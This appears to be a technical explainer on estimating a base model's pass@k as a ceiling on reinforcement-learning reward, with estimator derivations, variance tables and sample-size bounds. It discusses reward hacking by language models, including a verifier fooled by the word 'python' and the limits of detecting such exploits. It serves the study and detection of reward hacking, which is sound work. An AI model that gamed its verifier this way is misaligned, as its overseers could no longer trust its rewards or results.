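# Estimating a base model's pass@k as a ceiling on reinforcement learning reward

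## What a reward ceiling is and why pass@k can supply one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, chiefly mathematics and coding. The model receives a prompt and writes one complete output, called a rollout. A program called the verifier grades the rollout 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it does not. For a mathematics problem, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a stored one, and for a coding problem, it runs the model's program against unit tests. The training algorithm makes accepted rollouts more likely and rejected ones less likely, and this repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Here, "base model" means the model before this training, even if its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.

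Engineers follow a run by its mean reward. Since every rollout earns 0 or 1, the average reward on a single prompt estimates p, the probability that the verifier accepts one sample for that prompt. Another name for p is pass@1. The mean reward over the whole training set is therefore the average pass@1 of the current model on the training prompts. (Some runs add a small bonus for correct formatting, which has to come off before the two quantities match.)

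The verifier only approximates the task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) formalizes this with a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. RLVR maximizes the acceptance rate, which does not distinguish correct responses from accepted wrong ones. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward through outputs that the verifier accepts although they do not do the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the word "python" triggered a false acceptance. Training against that verifier left the model with a true pass@1 of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. Training did not exploit a similar flaw that caused false acceptances only half the time, so a verifier can be wrong without leading to reward hacking.

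Since the reward counts the verifier's acceptances, it can rise whether a run is honest or exploits the verifier. A reward ceiling is an outside estimate of the highest mean reward expected from honest training on a given set of prompts. A run that rises above it may be exploiting the verifier, but it may also have learned something the base model could not do, or the ceiling may be wrong.

### Pass@k as the score of a procedure

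Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is acceptable to the verifier. For a prompt with success probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The average of this quantity over a set of prompts is the model's coverage, which *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. The reward ceiling is the base model's coverage on the training prompts at a stated k. Since p is not known exactly, one draws n ≥ k samples and applies an unbiased estimator to the number that pass.

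Coverage is the mean reward that the following procedure earns over the training set. For each prompt, the procedure draws k samples from the base model, runs the verifier on each, and submits an accepted sample if there is one. It earns 1 if at least one sample passes and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward on the prompt is pass@k, which averages to the coverage over the training set. Brown and colleagues rely on the same fact when they observe that better coverage translates directly into a higher success rate on tasks with automatic verifiers.

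A trained model has a harder task than this procedure because it gets only one sample and cannot consult the verifier before submitting. To earn the same reward, it must solve on its first attempt the problems that the base model solves at least once in k attempts. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the objective of RLVR as compressing pass@k into pass@1.

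Suppose the base model solves prompt A half the time, prompt B once in a hundred tries, and prompt C never.

| Prompt | p | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.924 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | | 0.170 | 0.383 | 0.641 |

A run that learns to solve A every time and B half the time, without exploiting the verifier, earns a mean reward of 0.5. This is above the ceiling at k = 16 but below the ceiling at k = 256, so using k = 16 would wrongly flag the run. A second run solves A nine times in ten, no longer solves B, and gets the verifier to accept nonsense on C every time. Its mean reward is 0.633, which is below the ceiling at k = 256 even though more than half of that reward comes from the exploit. Comparing the reward on each prompt with that prompt's ceiling would reveal the exploit, because C has a ceiling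 of zero.

### Why honest training should stay below it

The case for the ceiling depends on the assumption that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and does not create new ones. Under this assumption, k must still be large enough that q, the success probability on a prompt after training, is no greater than the base model's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For prompt B, the base model needs 69 samples to match a trained success rate of 0.5 and 230 to match 0.9.

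A general bound follows. Suppose that training multiplies no prompt's success probability by more than M, so that p is at least q/M. The base model's pass@k is then at least 1 − (1 − q/M)^k. This is a concave function of q that starts at zero, so for any q between 0 and 1 it is at least q times its value at q = 1. Averaging over the prompts gives

mean reward ≤ coverage ÷ (1 − (1 − 1/M)^k).

If k is three times M, the divisor is at least 0.95, and the reward can exceed the ceiling by at most about 5% of the ceiling's value. A suitable k is therefore comfortably larger than the largest amplification an honest run could achieve.

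Nothing in the mathematics of RLVR caps M. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) shows that idealized training, with access to the full expected reward, multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. As that factor grows, any p above zero approaches 1. Under such training, a prompt that the base model solves once in a million tries would eventually count as solved and would cross any ceiling of practical size.

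Real runs fall short of the ideal because they learn from small samples. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, draws a group of G rollouts for each prompt and compares them with one another. If all of them fail, the comparison provides no learning signal. Zhou points out that this happens with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 92.3% for p = 0.01 and G = 8. Similarly, if a run draws R rollouts per prompt in total, and p stays at its base value until the first success, the chance of ever seeing a success is the base model's pass@R. This makes R a natural lower limit for k.

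The weak point is the condition that p stays constant, because training on one prompt also changes the model's behavior on others, which can lower or raise p. Zhou studies prompts whose rare correct solutions disappear before training has reinforced them. But in *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained on factual questions that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, and the reward on those questions rose steadily.

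Theory also gives a reason to expect that gains on some prompts will come with losses on others. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as a shift of weight among a fixed set of solution strategies. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. Those losses would hold down the mean reward. The result depends much on that assumption, though. Liu also shows that where one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, concentrating on it doesn't lower the success rate on any prompt. The ceiling is best understood as an expectation about how training usually goes, and a reward that crosses it is a reason to examine the run more closely.

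### Why k must be stated

As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for every prompt with p above zero, however small. In the three-prompt example, coverage tends to two thirds, and the ceiling still constrains reward only on C, where p is zero. Such prompts are rare for language models, which usually assign some probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

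The effect is already clear at k = 10,000. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, Brown and colleagues measured a coverage of 82.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 samples per problem, and 98.44% with 10,000. A run that hacks its reward can exceed a 98.44% ceiling by less than two points, which leaves little room to detect the hacking. For a single prompt with p = 0.0001, pass@256 is only 0.025 but pass@10,000 is 0.63, so the choice of k decides whether the prompt counts as mostly out of reach or mostly solved.

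At the other extreme, when k = 1, the ceiling equals the base model's mean reward, and any run that improves on the base model will exceed it. A reported reward ceiling of 67%, for example, is therefore meaningless without the value of k used to compute it.

### How far below the ceiling real runs sit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they paired each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with a public RLVR-trained version. They tested the pairs on six benchmarks, from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition. They also tested two RLVR-trained coding models on LiveCodeBench and other programming benchmarks, and a vision-language model on mathematics problems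 with images. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 and four others. In coding, a trained model solved 20 problems in a listed stretch of LiveCodeBench, and its base model solved all but one of them. Yue and colleagues checked by hand that most of the successes on the hardest math problems involved sound reasoning. They concluded that the base model bounds what current RLVR can reach, and they treated its pass@k as an upper bound. In slides for their NeurIPS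 talk, they reported the same pattern for models of up to 72 billion parameters and for Magistral-medium, which they describe as near the frontier.

Later work suggests that the overtaking is less certain. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested four of the trained models from that study on 1,000 problems, using a method that accounts for the strong correlation between pass@k estimates at neighboring values of k. The base model's curve visibly overtook the trained model's in all four pairs, but the overtaking lacked statistical support in three, and in the fourth it met the standard only narrowly, before correction for multiple tests. With a longer output limit and 1,060 new problems, Yang found well-supported overtaking in two 1.5-billion-parameter models but in neither of two larger ones.

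This dispute has limited bearing on the ceiling. It concerns whether the base model's pass@k exceeds the trained model's pass@k, but a reward ceiling only has to exceed the trained model's pass@1, which is never greater than its pass@k. If the two models have the same pass@128, the base model's pass@128 is a ceiling with a comfortable margin. A ceiling can still hold even if the trained model has the higher pass@k at every k.

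Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, the closest published match to the comparison at issue here. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems and held out 821 similar ones. On the training problems, the base model had a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@256 of 67.2%, which leaves 57.3 percentage points of room for improvement if pass@256 is taken as the ceiling. The table shows the GRPO run, with rollout counts calculated from the batch size of 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each.

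| Training step | Rollouts per training prompt | pass@1, training prompts | pass@1, held-out prompts | Distance below the ceiling (67.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 57.3 points |
| 150 | about 77 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 41.1 points |
| 300 | about 154 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 33.6 points |
| 450 | about 230 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 24.7 points |

After about 230 rollouts per prompt, close to the k of 256 that defines the ceiling, the model was still almost 25 points below it. Most of the later progress looks specific to the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training prompts and by 3.2 points on the held-out ones. A run that makes many passes over a small training set can therefore approach its ceiling without hacking or becoming much better at the task in general.

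Yue and colleagues call the difference between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1 the sampling efficiency gap. On the held-out problems, it was above 40 points for all six algorithms they tested (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). On the training prompts, where a reward ceiling applies, the gap calculated from their scores ranges from 35.8 points for DAPO to 42.8 for ReMax.

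Yue and colleagues saw the gap as a sign of how much current algorithms leave unused, but it also leaves room for reward hacking to go undetected. If all of the GRPO run's 26.1% at step 150 is honest, hacking could turn more than half of the failing rollouts into accepted ones before the mean reward reached the ceiling. A comparison over the whole training set will catch hacking that dominates a run, as in the "python" case, provided that the ceiling is well short of 100%. It will usually miss hacking on a tenth of the prompts. The check is much more powerful on groups of prompts where the base model has almost no coverage, because the ceiling there is so low that even a little hacking can exceed it.

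### Two ways for a ceiling to be wrong

A ceiling set too low causes false alarms, because training exceeds it even without reward hacking, while one set too high lets reward hacking go unnoticed.

Several measurement faults lower the estimated ceiling. One is using a k far below the number of rollouts that the run draws per prompt. Another is using a prompt or answer format that the base model has not learned to follow, so that the verifier rejects solutions that are correct in substance. Tight limits on output length also lower the estimate, because an unfinished answer counts as a failure. In Yang's tests, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its outputs, and its RLVR-trained versions had higher pass@k at every k measured. A badly chosen sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, can also lower coverage.

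The ceiling will be too high if k is too large or the answers are easy to guess. If a question has only a handful of plausible answers, 256 samples will probably include the right one whether or not the model can solve the problem. Verifier false positives, the wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, are a bigger problem because the same verifier normally grades both the training run and the base model's samples. If the base model stumbles on an exploit once in a hundred samples, that exploit alone brings the prompt's pass@256 to 0.92, by the same calculation as for prompt B, so the ceiling already includes the hack it was supposed to expose.

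Reward can also cross the ceiling without any measurement error. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to partly pre-trained models and saw pass@32 rise along with pass@1, which suggests that such runs can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

No published study appears to have measured how often a comparison with base-model pass@k catches reward hacking or raises a false alarm. The evidence so far is indirect. Kang and colleagues found that models' pass@64 before RLVR had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with their accuracy afterward, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. So pass@k helps predict where honest training will end up, but predicting rank well does not make it an upper bound. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when hacking will take over a run, using a simulator fitted to smaller runs instead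 of pass@k. It found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when this happens.

The most similar check is in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which counts a model as hacking once it earns more reward than a model trained on the same task without the loophole. That model's reward should be a much tighter reference point than pass@k, since it reflects what training actually achieves. But this method requires a copy of the task with the loophole removed, which a team can't build if it doesn't know where its loopholes are. The missing test could be run on testbeds like *Countdown-Code* (2026), which track the true reward separately during RLVR.

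## The unbiased estimator and its variance for one prompt

The ceiling for a training set is the average of the pass@k estimates for its prompts. For each prompt, a team draws n samples from the base model, counts the c samples that the verifier accepts, and uses c to estimate pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample. Substituting c/n for p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator is unbiased, but at k = 256 its estimate for a single prompt is still very noisy, even with a thousand samples.

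### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The plug-in estimate of pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, replaces p with the acceptance rate c/n. Although c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, the plug-in estimate is on average below the true pass@k whenever k is above 1 and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The failure term (1 − x)^k is convex in x, so (1 − c/n)^k averages more than (1 − p)^k over repeated measurements, and the plug-in estimate overstates the chance of failure.

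The plug-in estimate's bias is large when n is close to k. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a pass@256 of 0.924, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.80 with 256 samples and 0.90 with 1,024. Depending on p, the bias can reach about 17 percentage points when n = k and can still exceed 4 points when n = 4k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the estimator that is now standard, along with OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate was consistently too low, that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k, and that results could look better simply because someone drew more samples. A team that used the plug-in estimate as a reward ceiling could therefore raise the ceiling by doubling n, without any change to the base model. If the team kept n small, the ceiling would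 be too low and would cause false alarms.

The case against the plug-in estimate is its bias. *QuestA* (2025), which describes a method of training on problems with partial solutions as hints, instead criticizes the estimate for "excessive variance". But in simulations by Chen and colleagues, the unbiased estimator had slightly more variance than the plug-in when n was small.

### Counting subsets

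The standard estimator avoids the bias by counting. Out of the n samples, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. A choice contains no accepted sample only if all k come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The share of k-subsets that contain at least one success is therefore

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a team draws four samples, the verifier accepts one, and k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs include the accepted sample, so the unbiased estimate is 0.5. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is the chance of picking the accepted sample at least once in two draws with replacement. Drawing with replacement can pick the same failed sample twice, which can't happen when the model makes two fresh attempts.

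*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. Any k of the n samples, chosen before looking at the results, are independent draws from the model, so the probability that at least one of them passes is pass@k. The estimator scores every subset of k samples as 1 if at least one passes and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. The subsets overlap, so their scores are not independent, but the expected value of an average is still the average of the expected values, which all equal pass@k.

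Chen and colleagues proved the same thing with algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is a sum over the possible values i of c. Since C(n, i) · C(n − i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n − k, i), the denominator cancels, leaving (1 − p)^k times the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k trials. That total is 1, so the expected value is (1 − p)^k.

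This estimator has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator of pass@k. The count c contains all the information the samples carry about p, and the estimator is the only function of c that averages to pass@k for every p. Its minimum variance then follows from the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem. Reducing the variance further requires drawing more samples or accepting some bias.

### Computing it

The binomial coefficients become enormous. C(1024, 256) has 249 digits, and C(2048, 512) has about 500, well beyond what ordinary double-precision arithmetic can hold. Chen and colleagues therefore cancel the common factors first and multiply what is left term by term:

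estimate = 1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

The product has one factor for each accepted sample. If fewer than k samples failed, every subset of k samples contains a success, and the code returns 1 without computing the product. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, prints this routine as a short Python function. *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced an open code-writing model, also uses it because the direct calculation is unstable.

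The product form also shows that a single accepted sample gives an estimate of exactly k/n. While c is small, each further accepted sample reduces the remaining distance to 1 by roughly the same fraction. With n = 1,024 and k = 256, k/n is a quarter.

| Accepted samples (c) out of 1,024 | Plug-in estimate of pass@256 | Unbiased estimate of pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
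| 2 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

One accepted sample in a thousand raises the prompt's estimated ceiling from 0 to 0.25, and the estimate cannot take any value in between. If a prompt has p = 0.0001, its true pass@256 is 0.025, but the estimate will be 0 about 90% of the time and 0.25 about 9% of the time. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but no single estimate can be close to the true value.

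A single fluke acceptance, whether a lucky guess or a verifier error, raises a prompt's estimated ceiling from zero to 0.25. This matters for the per-prompt comparison, which can reveal an exploit on prompts the base model never solves.

### Why n must be at least k

The formula is undefined when n is smaller than k, since one cannot choose k samples from n. Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimator exists in that case.

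An estimator based on n samples assigns a number to each pattern of successes and failures. A pattern with s successes has probability p^s (1 − p)^(n−s), a polynomial in p of degree n. The estimator's expected value is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so its degree is at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k. An unbiased estimator's expected value must equal the target for every p between 0 and 1, which makes the two polynomials identical, so n must be at least k. Walder and Karkhanis derive this result from Kolmogorov's 1950 theorem that n yes-or-no trials allow unbiased estimation of a function of p exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n.

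No estimator of pass@2 from a single sample is unbiased for every p. Such an estimator has one value after a failure and another after a success, so its expected value is a linear function of p. Pass@2 is 2p − p², which is quadratic, so the two can be equal for at most two values of p, and the estimator is biased for all others.

So no estimator can give an unbiased pass@256 from 100 samples per prompt. Estimating it takes extrapolation, which needs assumptions about how p varies across prompts. For example, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses pooled priors when samples are scarce.

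### How noisy the estimate is

The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which one of their Codex models had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. They drew 200 samples per problem and reported k up to 100. For the two easier problems, pass@100 is practically 1, and so is the estimate. The third has a true pass@100 of 0.39. The expected number of successes in 200 samples is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, which gives an estimate of 0, a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives 0.5, and an 18% chance of two, which gives 0.75. The standard error for this problem, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is 0.32.

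Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the exact variance for one prompt. Write h(c) for the estimate when the verifier accepts c samples. The variance is the average of h(c)² over the binomial distribution of c, minus the square of the true value:

variance = Σ C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) h(c)² − (1 − (1 − p)^k)², summed over c from 0 to n.

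For any p, a computer can evaluate this sum almost instantly. Milletarì and Kundu also give an equivalent form that shows where the variance comes from. Two random subsets of k samples that share r samples contain 2k − r different samples, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If the subsets never overlapped, this probability would always be (1 − p)^(2k), and the variance would be zero. The more the subsets overlap, the less new information each one adds. Two random subsets share k²/n samples on average, which is 64 when n = 1,024 and k = 256, and all 256 when n = k.

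When n is much larger than k, the variance is close to

k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n.

There are two common ways to derive this formula. Walder and Karkhanis use Hoeffding's theory of statistics that average over subsets. *MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pre-training, uses the simpler delta method. The observed rate c/n has variance p(1 − p)/n, and a small error in p changes pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that error. Multiplying the variance by the square of this factor gives the formula.

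For small p, the factor is close to k, so at k = 256 an error in the measured success rate can become more than 200 times larger in the estimated ceiling. With n = 1,024, k = 256 and p = 1/512, the variance of the pass@k estimate is about 24 times that of a single yes-or-no trial. *MaP* concludes from the same formula that the variance is drastically lower than that of a single trial, which is true for small k or easy prompts but not in this case.

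The approximate variance peaks at p = 1/(2k), where its derivative is zero. At that point, pass@k is about 0.39 and the variance is about 0.18k/n. For k = 256, the noisiest prompts are therefore those the base model solves about once in 500 tries. The variance is lower for prompts with much higher p, which have many successes and a pass@k close to 1, and for prompts with much lower p, which nearly always give an estimate of 0.

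The approximation understates the variance when n is close to k. At n = k, there is only one subset of size k, so the estimate is 1 if any sample passed, which happens with probability pass@k, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is pass@k × (1 − pass@k), which reaches 0.25 when pass@k is one half. The approximate formula gives 0.18 in that case.

The table below shows the largest standard error over all values of p for a single prompt at k = 256. The exact figures hardly depend on k once k is large, so the table can also be used for other large values of k.

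| n | n for k = 256 | Smallest estimate above 0 | Worst-case standard error, exact | Worst-case standard error, large-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 256 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 2k | 512 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| 4k | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| 16k | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.107 |

The standard error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. At k = 256, reducing the worst-case standard error to 10 percentage points takes about 4,800 samples for the prompt, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 19,000.

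The large-n formula can also be inaccurate away from the worst case. For the prompt with p = 0.01, the exact standard error at n = 1,024 is 7.3 points, while the formula gives 6.1. The exact sum takes no extra work, so there is little reason to use the approximation except for planning.

A simpler unbiased method would split 1,024 samples into four blocks of 256 and report the share of blocks with a success. Its worst-case standard error is 0.25, not much more than the 0.222 in the table for averaging over all subsets. Averaging over all subsets helps more for prompts that the base model solves fairly often. At p = 0.01, its standard error is 0.073, compared with 0.13 for the blocks.

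In practice p is unknown, so one substitutes c/n for it to estimate the standard error. With one accepted sample out of 1,024, the pass@256 estimate is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, so the prompt could be almost out of reach, or the model could solve it in most sets of 256 tries. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when c = 0 the estimated standard error is zero, which does not show that p is zero.

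### The rules of thumb

Published work mostly sets n at a small multiple of k. Chen and colleagues use 200 samples, twice their largest k, and *CodeGen* uses the same numbers. *QuestA* requires n to be at least 2k. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend 2k to 4k in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, a study of language models that fill in a text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right.

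Other teams fix n and let k vary below it. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses 20 samples per problem for checks during training and 128 for its deeper evaluations. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses 1,024 on every benchmark. Yue and colleagues raised k to 1,024, their full number of samples per problem, where the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1.

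Of these rules, the one from Fang and colleagues comes with a calculation. They found the worst-case variance for a single problem, as above, divided it by the number of problems in each benchmark, and used the result to calculate a 95% margin of error for the benchmark's average. With n = 32 and k = 16, the margin was ±5.0 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. With n = 128 and k = 32, it was ±7.9 points on the 30 problems of an AIME competition. Converting these margins back to single-problem standard errors gives about 0.33 and 0.22, which match the table at n = 2k and n = 4k.

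So the rule is sound for its intended use, estimating the average score on a benchmark, where errors on separate problems partly cancel, but not for single prompts. A standard error of 22 points is too large to tell whether one prompt's ceiling is nearer 0.2 or 0.6, and at n = 2k a single success raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5. Comparing reward with the ceiling prompt by prompt requires n of at least 16k, and even then only large differences will be meaningful.

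Fang and colleagues add that real errors should be smaller than these bounds, because p is rarely at its worst value on every problem and is often exactly 0 on hard ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark with a broad mix of difficulty, but errors can be closer to the bounds on RLVR training sets, which teams often filter. *QuestA*, for example, started from 220,000 mathematics problems, ran a small model eight times on each, and kept the roughly 26,000 that the model solved at most once. This removes the easy prompts, whose pass@k estimates have almost no error, and leaves a larger share of prompts whose estimates depend on a few successes.

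The advice also depends on the comparison being made. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues found in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings of models when samples are limited. Ranking two models means comparing two noisy estimates, while a ceiling compares only one noisy pass@k with a training reward that usually averages over many rollouts.

### What the formulas assume

Everything above assumes that the n results for a prompt are independent trials with the same p, and that n is fixed in advance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) discusses a clear violation, in which evaluators set n to the number of test cases run on a single program, even though ten tests of one program are only one attempt at the problem. Violations in a sampling pipeline are usually harder to notice.

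Reused random seeds are one cause. If a job draws 256 samples and someone restarts it three times with the same seeds, the log lists 1,024 results but only 256 different outputs, each recorded four times. For a prompt with p = 1/256, the true pass@256 is 0.63, while the estimate from this log averages about 0.50. The estimated ceiling is too low because the subsets can contain copies of the same output, much as they would if drawn with replacement. The standard error is also wrong, because the formula counts four times as many independent samples as there are.

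The remedy is to check the seeds and request records. Deleting identical texts is a poor substitute, because a model can produce the same short answer many times in independent draws. Deleting those copies inflates the success rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right.

Cached outputs do more damage. If the server returns its first response to a prompt for every later request, all n results are the same, and c is either 0 or n. The estimate is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it averages p, which is pass@1, even if it is reported as pass@256. Caching only the model's processing of the prompt, which *MaP* includes in its cost estimates for repeated sampling, is harmless because the model still samples a new output each time.

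If a nondeterministic grader errs at random and independently on every call, the formulas still hold, with p as the probability, over both sampling and grading, that an output is accepted. They no longer hold if the errors are clustered. For example, if an overloaded machine causes unit tests to time out for half of the 1,024 samples, those samples all count as failures, and the pass@256 estimate is roughly an estimate of pass@128. Regrading a few hundred stored outputs and comparing the verdicts would reveal either kind of error.

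A change in p during sampling has a similar effect. Pooling samples from different checkpoints, prompt templates or temperatures gives an estimate for the mixture, not for any one setup. The base model, prompt, sampling settings and grader therefore have to be the same for every sample.

Stopping at a prompt's first success saves compute but breaks the last assumption, because n then depends on the results. If the first success arrives within k samples, the code returns 1, and these cases alone contribute pass@k to the average estimate. A first success after more than k samples gives an estimate of k/n, which pushes the average above pass@k and makes the ceiling too high. Drawing extra samples only for the prompts that had no successes also biases the ceiling upward, since it can raise estimates that were 0 but leaves the others unchanged. A team that wants to stop at the first success can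 still get an unbiased estimate by recording only whether it came within the first k samples, but that estimate has the coin-flip variance of n = k.

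## How many samples a ceiling at large k needs

At k = 256, an accurate ceiling for a single prompt takes thousands of samples, but a ceiling for a whole training set takes far fewer per prompt. Pooling samples across prompts also gives a tight limit for a group of prompts with no successes. These prompts need the most care, because their estimated pass@k and its estimated standard error are both zero.

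### Prompts with no success

If the verifier rejects all n samples for a prompt, the probability p that a sample passes may be zero or just small. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit is close to 3/n. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same relation for the number of samples needed to produce a given text. If a model produces the text with probability p, about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

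If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k fresh samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which equals (1 − p)^n raised to the power k/n. When n samples have all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Samples, all rejected | n for k = 256 | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
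| k | 256 | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| 4k | 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.53 |
| 16k | 4,096 | 0.07% | 0.17 |
| 58k | about 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.05 |

If all n samples for a prompt fail and n = k, the estimated ceiling is 0, but the true pass@k could be as high as 0.95 at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that pass@k is below 0.05, n/k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, again with every sample failing. At k = 256, that is about 15,000 samples for one prompt.

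Unlike the exact binomial limit used above, common ways of computing error bars miss this uncertainty entirely. The bootstrap resamples the observed results, so if they are all zeros, every resample is all zeros too. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that both bootstrap and Student intervals then collapse to [0, 0].

Measuring a small p accurately takes even more samples than detecting it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives about 1/p samples for detection and about 1/(η²p) for a reliable estimate, where η is the relative error. For a prompt with p = 1/512, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 51,000 samples.

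### Bounding a group of prompts

Suppose the verifier rejects all n samples from each of M prompts. If p is a prompt's chance of passing on a single sample, the probability of this result is the product of (1 − p)^n over the prompts, which is at most exp(−n × the sum of p over the prompts). This probability is below 5% when the sum exceeds 3/n, so with 95% confidence the average p is at most 3/(nM).

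Pass@k is never more than kp, because kp is the expected number of successes in k tries and the chance of at least one cannot exceed it. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses this inequality to bracket pass@k. Combining it with the limit on the average p gives

mean pass@k ≤ 3k/(nM).

For 100 prompts with 1,024 failed samples each, the limit at k = 256 is 0.75%. For one prompt with 1,024 failed samples, the limit is 53%, so pooling makes it about 70 times tighter. Pooling does not require the prompts to be equally difficult.

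A slightly tighter limit is 1 − 0.05^(k/(nM)), which is the single-prompt formula with nM samples in place of n. The 58 × k samples therefore apply to the group's total. At k = 256, 15 prompts with 1,024 samples each are enough to certify that their mean pass@k is below 0.05.

The limit applies only to the mean. One of the 100 prompts could have a pass@256 of 0.53 if the other 99 were at zero. The limit is therefore acceptable for comparison with the group's mean reward, but it does not establish that any particular prompt is out of reach.

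The group limit, unlike the unbiased estimator, also works when n is smaller than k. With 100 samples on each of 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.77% at k = 256. The total number of samples, nM, has to be well above 3k, or the limit is too close to 1 to be useful.

A few successes raise the limit but leave it useful. The 3 in the formula is the 95% upper limit on the expected number of successes when none is observed. It becomes 4.7 after one success, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five. Five successes among the 102,400 samples would raise the limit from 0.75% to 2.6%.

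### Choosing the group on separate samples

The limit is not valid when applied to the same samples used to choose the group. If the group is formed by sampling every prompt and keeping the ones with no success, those samples contain no successes by construction.

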